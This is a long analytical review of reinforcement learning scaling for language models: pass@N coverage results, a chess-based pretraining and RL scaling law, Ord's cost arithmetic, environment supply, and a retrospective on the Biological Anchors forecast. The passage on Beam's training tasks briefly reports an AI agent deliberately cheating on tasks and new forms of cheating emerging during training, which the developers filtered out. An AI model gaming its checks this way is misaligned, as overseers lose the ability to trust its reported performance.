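Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and others, 2025) reported that it did. According to Khatri and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Keeping the training stable required several special measures, including resets like those in *Scaling Up RL*.

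#### The BoxNet results

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RLVR on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
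| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

On BoxNet, the base model rarely succeeded, and training increased both measures. Adding code to the training problems raised pass@1,024 on BoxNet to 67%. On MATH500, the base model could already solve almost every problem with enough attempts, so training could raise coverage only slightly and could also lower it. This agrees with Liu's finding that large gains in coverage tend to occur where the base model is weak. The AIME results are weaker evidence because each exam has only 30 problems and each change amounts to two of them.

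Cheng and colleagues explain the difference by how training shifts probability among strategies. Raising the chance of success on a problem from 0.01% to 1% hardly affects pass@1, but it raises the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts from 10% to nearly 100%. If training makes a rare but necessary strategy even rarer, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts falls instead. On one programming problem, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it never succeeded, because all its programs were too slow.

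The researchers used another AI model to classify the strategies in 16 answers per question from before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been too rare in the base model to appear in only 16 answers.

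This account reconciles the measurements but leaves open whether RLVR can create a new strategy. Cheng assumes a fixed set of strategies and proves that pass@N can rise without new ones. Because of that assumption, the proof cannot show that new strategies never appear.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means for a model to already have an ability before training. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve anything, and a cut-off at 1,024 attempts is arbitrary. On one BoxNet problem, the model Gemma-3-12B-IT failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. The earlier failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so the ability may have been there in some sense, but nobody could have used it.

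The practical value of pass@N depends on whether something can pick out the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 1,000 attempts and keep one that works, so a loss of coverage means they can solve fewer problems. Someone who wants a single answer to a question they cannot check benefits only from improvements in pass@1.

Rare successes also matter for further training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 16 answers to it, the chance that at least one is right is 1.6%. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. The base model's abilities therefore limit how much reinforcement learning can achieve with a given amount of compute.

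### How pretraining changes the returns

Measuring that dependence requires varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which is very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they used GRPO to train the models on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

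The researchers ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and found

R = f(Lpt) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

Here R is pass@1, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and Cref is a fixed reference level of 10^20 FLOP. Lpt is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, f, is the score at the reference level, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second, g, is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C. It grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T and more weakly with N.

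Better pretraining raised scores at a given amount of reinforcement learning and made additional reinforcement learning more productive. The models' ranking by pretraining loss almost perfectly matched their ranking by later score, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the reference level. Pretraining loss predicted performance after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted performance just before reinforcement learning.

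The law can also be used to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When total compute was small, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. These percentages apply to chess and may be quite different for language models.

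On pass@16, reinforcement learning added little to the larger chess models, and extra pretraining often helped more. Tracking the probability of each legal move showed why. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The models learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

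To see whether the law holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and saved 14 versions, after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. This supports the general pattern, but only for one model size. The law also approximates the S-curve with a straight line, so it overestimates how much additional reinforcement learning helps strong models on easy puzzles, where those models already scored close to the maximum.

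Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that post-training cannot easily make up for weak pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to combine two facts without writing out the steps. Fine-tuning could supply such missing skills only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

Forecasts that add separate terms for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as in the invented example with C and R, are therefore too simple. A forecaster who measured the benefit of reinforcement learning on a weak base model would underestimate it for a stronger one. If Shen's law held for the largest models, the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 would also make its later reinforcement learning more productive.

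### What a ceiling means

A fitted ceiling describes one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems. Once that model's score is close to A, more compute with the same recipe and problems improves it almost not at all. We can infer much less from the ceiling about reinforcement learning as a method. Within a single project, Khatri and colleagues measured ceilings from 0.52 to 0.71, and Scout passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

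The training problems matter as well as the recipe. A run can level off because the model has used up the problems of suitable difficulty. Developers might then need harder or different problems, since more of the same kind may not help much. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times did.

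A ceiling in mathematics does not apply to other subjects. Training on mathematics raised the score of Cheng's Qwen model on a planning benchmark from 54% to 66%, but lowered its score on a test of using software tools from 31% to 23%. Gemma's score fell on the planning benchmark and rose on the tool test. In Tan's experiments, training on mathematics barely helped with programming or science, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

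All these runs were small compared with those of the leading companies, whose returns the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated from published charts. They still matter for any long extrapolation of such charts, because if individual runs level off, projecting a steady trend across several generations of models assumes that developers will keep raising the level at which runs plateau, through better base models, new training problems or changes to the training method.

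## Whether reinforcement learning is running out at the largest scale

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the leading AI companies had nearly exhausted the gains available from reinforcement learning at low cost. He observed that this training helps models mostly by letting them think for longer. More of it also helps, but Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the improvement from 100 times more inference compute. Developers could afford such increases only because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord concluded that most later gains will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

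Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts the link with longer thinking. It disputes the 10,000-fold estimate and the idea that high inference costs will last, but does not address the 5.5-fold calculation.

### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

Ord took the estimate from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. They show accuracy on two versions of the AIME mathematics exam, with compute on a logarithmic axis:

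| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% → 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% → 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and then o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% → 88% | 15.5 |

Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute. The same gain takes about 4,300 times the reinforcement learning compute if each tenfold increase adds 16.5 points, and about 7,400 times if it adds 15.5. The figure of 10,000 is correct only if the slope for reinforcement learning is exactly half the slope for inference.

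Ord also compared whole models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. The tenfold increase in training therefore had the same effect as a threefold increase in thinking, which agrees with the charts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This would fit the same pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that figure is an assumption, so the comparison adds little support.

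Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pretraining compute, so an equal improvement from inference would take about three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many, it would take six, or a million times more compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a million times as much compute would require five new data centres for each of those GPUs and five years of the world's electricity.

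Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay largely fixes the missing numbers by including a copy of the o1 charts on which OpenAI printed the relative amounts of compute. But all the training curves come from one company and one kind of exam, and the longest curve joins results from two models that OpenAI may have trained differently.

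A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scores rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO. Doubling OpenAI's slope would close the gap between reinforcement learning and inference, and cut the million-fold increase to a thousand-fold one. Epoch AI concedes that those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. It argues that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably steepened the slope since. That is plausible, but Epoch AI has no measurements from the largest runs to confirm it.

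Developers' reports from 2026 describe steady improvement, which is compatible with Ord's slopes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 GPUs in which scores kept rising with "no sign of a plateau". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through the run. Compute tripled over that period, so the score rose at a rate of 16 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the slopes for AIME, though the similarity may be a coincidence. A threefold increase is too small to distinguish a straight line from an S-curve.

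### The cost of longer thinking

Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built on it, to separate the effect of training from that of thinking time. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only moderately better on an AIME exam. Most of its improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the one-time cost of training such early reasoning models, but every answer that uses 30 times the tokens costs about 30 times as much.

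Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 did it with 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs across tasks fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of cheaper chips, more efficient software, more concise reasoning, and small models that learn from the reasoning of larger ones. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

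Falling prices help customers who can wait. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, at the fastest of those rates it would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. A customer who always needs the newest abilities pays the launch price, which can keep rising if each generation uses longer chains of reasoning. The fall in prices could also slow down. Epoch AI notes that models below a certain size may never work well as general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the output of larger ones, because these small models tend to be more brittle in use.

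Reinforcement learning can also make thinking more efficient. Reflection AI saved several versions of Beam during its run and tested them on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Later versions scored higher with the same amount of thinking, and their scores kept rising with extra thinking over a wider range. All the versions share one base model, so comparing them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing the two Sonnet models does.

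### What the next tenfold increase costs

If a developer spends r times as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, total training cost is proportional to 1 + r. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies that total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

If r is 0.01, the total rises by only 9%. If r is 1, it rises from 2 to 11, which is the 5.5-fold increase in Ord's argument. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached an r of 1. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it.

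Some developers have since published enough to calculate r. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares three models by GPU-hours:

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | r | Effect of tenfold more reinforcement learning on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 0.05 | × 1.4 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | 7.1 | over 1.7 | × 6.7 |
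| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 0.11 (estimated) | 0.44 | 4 | × 8.2 |

The figures for Beam follow from Reflection AI's own account of just under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs and four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 of the same type. For Inkling 2 Small, Lambert had to estimate the number of pretraining GPUs.

A developer with a high ratio may still be able to scale up reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to more efficient pretraining, which took less than three days. The model's reinforcement learning used about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's, so a company with Reflection's budget could still increase it more than tenfold.

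GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because the chips spend much of their time writing answers one token at a time, which uses them inefficiently. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for any one token) and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. With 100 million answers, reinforcement learning would match pretraining in FLOP only if the average answer were about 180,000 tokens long. This estimate leaves out the computation for attention, which is considerable for long texts. GPU-hours are still the better measure of cost, since a company pays for a chip whether it is busy or not.

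Only outside estimates exist of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. Lambert reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts pretraining at 67% of the two companies' combined compute in early 2024 and 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

Theory gives no clear answer on what share of compute should go to reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) concludes that pretraining should get the most compute, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. Shen and colleagues found only the rise in their chess models. Both results come from settings much simpler than a commercial language model, so they are weak evidence on whether the companies are overspending.

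#### When the expense is worth it

A company can use Ord's exchange rate to work out whether to pay for the next increase in reinforcement learning. Suppose it spends T on training, half of it on reinforcement learning, and D on running the model over its lifetime. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would add 4.5T to the training bill. Getting the same improvement from three times as much thinking would add 2D to the running costs. The extra training is therefore cheaper if D is more than 2.25 times T.

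A company with hundreds of millions of users might well meet that condition. The following tenfold increase would add 45T, and running costs would have to be at least 22.5 times the original training cost to justify it. These figures fit Ord's expectation of "another jump or two" before cheap growth ends. The incentive to continue depends on how much people use the model, so equal spending on the two stages is not a natural stopping point.

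#### The forecast of May 2025

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, foresaw part of this in May 2025. Compute for reasoning training was then growing much faster than training compute as a whole, and he forecast that its growth would slow to the overall rate by 2026.

Some slowdown was inevitable, because post-training compute cannot grow faster than total compute forever. On SemiAnalysis's figures, post-training's share of the two companies' total compute grew 11-fold between early 2024 and late 2026, to 55%. That share can grow by a further factor of 1.8 at most, which would bring it to 100%. So if those figures are roughly right, the period in which post-training grew much faster than the total has ended or soon will. Establishing that it ended in 2026 would require yearly figures for reinforcement learning from the companies themselves.

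The forecast is easier to defend as a claim about spending than about ability. If developers find better training methods or more useful tasks, models can keep improving at the same pace even as compute grows more slowly.

### Why the method beat expectations

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. At a pretraining loss of 2, each token carries about 2.9 bits of information that the model failed to predict. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) A text of 10,000 tokens therefore offers up to 29,000 bits. If a model writes a 10,000-token answer and a program marks it right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the outcome is more predictable and the mark carries an average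 of 0.08 bits.

Yet reinforcement learning did better than many in the field expected. Dwarkesh Patel discussed the reasons with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 episode of his Dwarkesh Podcast. The researchers were John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT; Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the episode, summarises their answers.

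Millidge argued that most of the bits in ordinary fine-tuning are noise. A model that learns from worked solutions has to match every token, including wording that makes no difference to the result, whereas the single bit from an automatic check depends only on whether the answer was right. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, similarly suggests that learning little per answer may be an advantage, because the training changes only what it needs to and leaves the model's other knowledge intact. If they are right, the number of bits in a reward understates its value, though each reward still requires the compute to generate a whole answer.

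Millidge's other explanation was mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. Millidge estimates that large amounts of synthetic reasoning text now bring a model about 80% of the way to its final level before reinforcement learning starts. This would explain why reinforcement learning works so well, but it would also mean that some of the progress people credit to it came from better data. A forecast based on reinforcement learning compute alone would then omit an input that grew at the same time.

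O'Neill pointed out that a model's success rate on one task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during training, while the average over many tasks rises smoothly. If 40 tasks make this jump at different times, each raises the average by only about two points, so the curve looks steady until every task has jumped. O'Neill added that practice on shorter tasks helps models with longer ones. On this account, steady progress requires a supply of tasks that are just within reach.

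According to Schulman, one drawback of the method is that models trained this way write less varied fiction and reuse the same themes and character names. Cheng and colleagues found that their model's problem-solving strategies narrowed in a similar way.

### Progress since October 2025

The leading models kept improving after Ord's essay, when they should have stalled if reinforcement learning had been the only source of progress and had soon run out. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend for reasoning models. METR's time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic pointed to faster progress. Smaller companies released new models in the autumn, including Beam and Inkling 2 Small.

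These gains are weak evidence against Ord's view, because he expected reinforcement learning to deliver a little more and thinking time to keep helping after that. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, so much of later models' ability may come from stronger base models. A stronger base model probably makes reinforcement learning more productive too, so it is hard to separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

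The period before that is closer to a clean test. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index. If SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, larger pretraining runs explain none of that gain. But during that period OpenAI also let its models think for longer and may have improved their mid-training data, so reinforcement learning compute doesn't explain the whole gain.

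A proper test would start from one base model, vary only the amount of reinforcement learning, and compare the results at equal thinking time. Beam's DeepSWE results come close, but they cover a single run of a model pretrained with far less compute than the largest models.

### Tasks that a model can practise

Compute helps reinforcement learning only if there are suitable tasks to use it on. The usual requirement is that a program can check the result. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it at once, each from exactly the same starting point.

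Programming meets both conditions, since developers can copy software and its tests as often as they like. Using a computer the way an office worker does meets only one, because developers can easily check whether an online order went through, but a shop will soon block a thousand AI agents practising the same purchase. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason for slow progress on computer use, alongside a shortage of good visual training data and the roughly one million tokens that each hour of video takes. Developers can build replicas of popular websites and applications for agents to practise on, but this takes a lot of work.

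Other skills are even harder to practice through repeated attempts. A company, a court case or an election campaign may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decisions mattered. Simulating such a task would require simulating much of the world around it.

#### The supply of environments

An environment is a training task together with its software and automatic check. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

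Reflection AI collected several million tasks for Beam and kept fewer than a million. For tasks that use a command line, a reference solution had to pass the check all five times, and a program that did nothing had to fail every time. A strong model then attempted each task, and Reflection dropped those it could not solve. Another AI agent tried to cheat, and Reflection removed every task on which it succeeded. The company continued to discard tasks as new forms of cheating appeared during training.

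As models improve, fewer of the available tasks are hard enough to teach them anything. Reflection AI found that free public environments helped in the early stages but needed heavy filtering for a model as strong as Beam. The environments it bought were good but expensive.

Its answer was to have AI agents make more training environments. An agent takes a working program, removes a substantial feature along with its tests, and writes a description of what is missing. The model being trained must rebuild the feature, and hidden tests check the result. Better agents can produce harder tasks of this kind, and Patel expects them to build realistic replicas of office software too. The shortage of environments may therefore ease in software as AI improves, but agents cannot create more real-world events, such as elections, for models to train on.

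#### Transfer to other tasks

How much the shortage matters depends on whether practice in one area improves performance in another. If it does, developers may not need an environment for every skill. The evidence from Beam's run is mixed. The model's BrowseComp score rose before it had trained on any search or browsing tasks, so the gain must have come from practice on something else. But for about a quarter of the run, Reflection AI trained the model only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores stayed level. Software engineering is more similar to competitive programming than web research is, so it is hard to predict from the subjects alone where transfer will occur.

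Patel sees the supply chain as a sign of weak transfer, because a system that learned as people do would not need special training for each piece of software. That inference is uncertain, since a company might buy such training just to get a useful product to customers sooner.

The researchers on the podcast were more hopeful. In Patel's interview, Millidge could imagine AI that excels in every environment people build and still disappoints in the real world, but he thought this unlikely and said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. O'Neill's point about longer tasks also implies some transfer. Patel sees a tentative hint that transfer is limited in Amodei's remark that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. He considers it an open empirical question whether a thousand times more spending on environments would produce general ability.

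Models could gain some of the experience that environments lack from real use. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes into answering customers, and the models learn almost nothing from it. One method under study, on-policy self-distillation, trains a model to respond as it would if it could see the full record of a long working session. The method needs no automatic check, so in principle a model could use it to learn from work that nobody can repeat. But a single customer's sessions contain very little data by the standards of current training methods, which typically need many examples of the same thing.

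## Forecasts of advanced AI from computing power

Ord's calculations concern the next one or two increases in reinforcement learning, but other forecasters have used trends in compute to look decades ahead. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy and usually called the Biological Anchors report. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, projected how much developers could afford in each future year, and worked out when they could afford enough.

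### The compute required

Cotra took the human brain as the main guide and used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because network designs in 2020 were relatively crude. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, similar to the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the length of each example in subjective seconds. It depends on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

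Cotra was least sure about H, which she thought could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this range alone spans more than seven orders of magnitude. The median estimate was about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons and 10^38 FLOP for long ones. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train.

Automated customer service was one of Cotra's examples of a short horizon. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, for which it gets feedback after every token. Cotra suggested pretraining a language model on web text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and then improving it with reinforcement learning from human preferences. OpenAI used almost the same recipe for InstructGPT two years later, so the report did not overlook human feedback. Long horizons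 might be necessary if transformative AI required abilities that evolution had shaped over whole generations.

Three of Cotra's six "anchors" were versions of this calculation with short, medium and long horizons. The others were based on the amount of information in the human genome, the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the computation all animal brains performed over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

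Cotra projected how much effective compute developers could afford. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The projection of training compute depended on how much developers would spend and how fast hardware prices would fall. Cotra's median estimate was that the required compute would become affordable in 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

### Assumed and actual growth

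By 2026 there was enough data to check the growth rates. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI. The assumed growth in training compute is implied by the other two assumptions.

| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

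(The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.)

Algorithmic efficiency was supposed to improve by 30% a year and improved by about 200%. To see how much this matters, suppose that effective compute has to grow by G orders of magnitude and grows by a constant factor g each year. The wait is then

years = G / log10(g)

From GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, which is near the middle of Cotra's range, G is 12:

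| Growth rates used | g | Years | Date reached, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Measured training compute, assumed algorithms | 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Assumed training compute, measured algorithms | 8.3 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only algorithmic efficiency makes the date almost nine years earlier, while correcting only training compute makes it less than four years earlier. Even the uncorrected date of 2042 is earlier than Cotra's median, because her full model also included a slowdown in spending growth and gave weight to much higher compute requirements.

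The same formula can be used to calculate how much the choice of anchor changes the forecast date. Short and long horizons differ by roughly seven orders of magnitude, which effective compute would take 12.6 years to grow through at the assumed rate and 6.8 years at the measured rate. Faster growth therefore reduces the error in the date caused by misjudging the amount of compute required.

#### Where the 30% came from

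Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built.

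Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. If Cotra had used that figure unchanged, the 12 orders of magnitude would have taken 18.0 years instead of 21.6. Her cautious adjustment therefore added 3.6 years, and her source added another five by measuring progress on the wrong kind of task. Alexander explains that the measured speed can differ tenfold between an easy task, on which researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, which is another reason to expect higher figures from demanding tasks.

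Although Cotra allowed for uncertainty about this number, the forecast was still too certain. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that the model treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range. Partly for that reason, the report gave a less than 10% chance to dates as early as the median estimate when Alexander was writing.

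### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training improvements, published a model that allows for AI speeding up AI research. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute required. He then divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (Alexander puts Cotra's median a year later than 2052.)

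Alexander also cites a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, which moved its forecast from 2040 to 2030, as evidence that a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error. The recalculation used Epoch AI's growth rates, but it also lowered the compute required by almost four orders of magnitude, on the grounds that existing models could already do a small share of AI research. Updating only the growth rates moved the date to late 2034, while updating only the compute requirement moved it to 2032. The estimate of required compute therefore mattered at least as much in Davidson's model as the rate of progress.

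The default settings of Davidson's interactive model also imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. If algorithmic progress is still set at 30%, developers' training compute would also have grown much faster than the model assumed. The algorithmic error would then account for 57% of the shortfall, measured in logarithms, instead of about three quarters. It remains the largest single error in growth, but attributing the shortfall to "one parameter" overstates its share.

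### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, criticized the method itself in 2021. He distrusted the anchors because the computation in a brain may be a poor guide to the computation needed by a machine that works differently. He also expected a paradigm shift that no estimate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, nobody could have built a useful aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on existing methods. If the existing approach to AI was going to take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a better one before then.

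Effective compute can represent an efficiency gain, f(mC), but it does not naturally represent a new input, as in f(C, R). Yudkowsky in effect objects that a new input would start to matter before 2050 and make the projection irrelevant.

Alexander concludes that no such change had come by 2026. He identifies two accelerations in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster in about 2010, which Cotra knew about, and time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when models started using more compute for thinking. He considers the 2024 change too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and measurable, and that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner. He attributes the faster progress to deep learning producing results quickly, rather than to something replacing it.

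A reply on the forum LessWrong defends Yudkowsky, arguing that thinking time was exactly the kind of change he had in mind because it altered how progress scales with compute, the relationship Cotra relied on. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. The reply concedes that the change feels smaller than the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A commenter objects that thinking time provided about two years of progress almost free but can't do so repeatedly, since long chains of thought soon cost more than hiring a person.

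The reply also questions whether averaging several anchors makes the result more reliable. If a calculation multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This works only if every number is roughly right. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the reply argues that this is a sign that the process of choosing anchors had become disconnected from the question. Alexander had argued that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave an estimate close to the most plausible one. The reply objects that absurd extremes also cast doubt on the estimates between them. Cancelling makes the final number less sensitive to the nematode figure, but it does not show that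 the number is right.

The threefold annual improvement that Cotra missed is close to what Ho and colleagues found in pretraining results from 2012 to 2023, before any reasoning model existed. Cotra would therefore have underestimated algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented reasoning models, which supports Alexander. Part of Yudkowsky's objection still stands, however. Forecasters can convert a new paradigm into a compute-equivalent gain and add it to algorithmic progress once it has arrived, but nobody could have done so in 2020 for methods that did not yet exist.

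Nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's date was, because transformative AI in her sense had not arrived by late 2026. Alexander therefore judges a date in the 2050s implausible by comparing it with newer forecasts, many of which use the same method as hers.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Replacing Cotra's 30% with a better figure is difficult because different ways of measuring algorithmic progress give very different results. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction a year, but it covers only how well models predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study led by Anson Ho, puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given point on it falls about sixfold each year.

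Benchmarks should give a higher figure than pretraining loss, because they also capture gains from human feedback and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer, since the measured savings come from data as well as algorithms.

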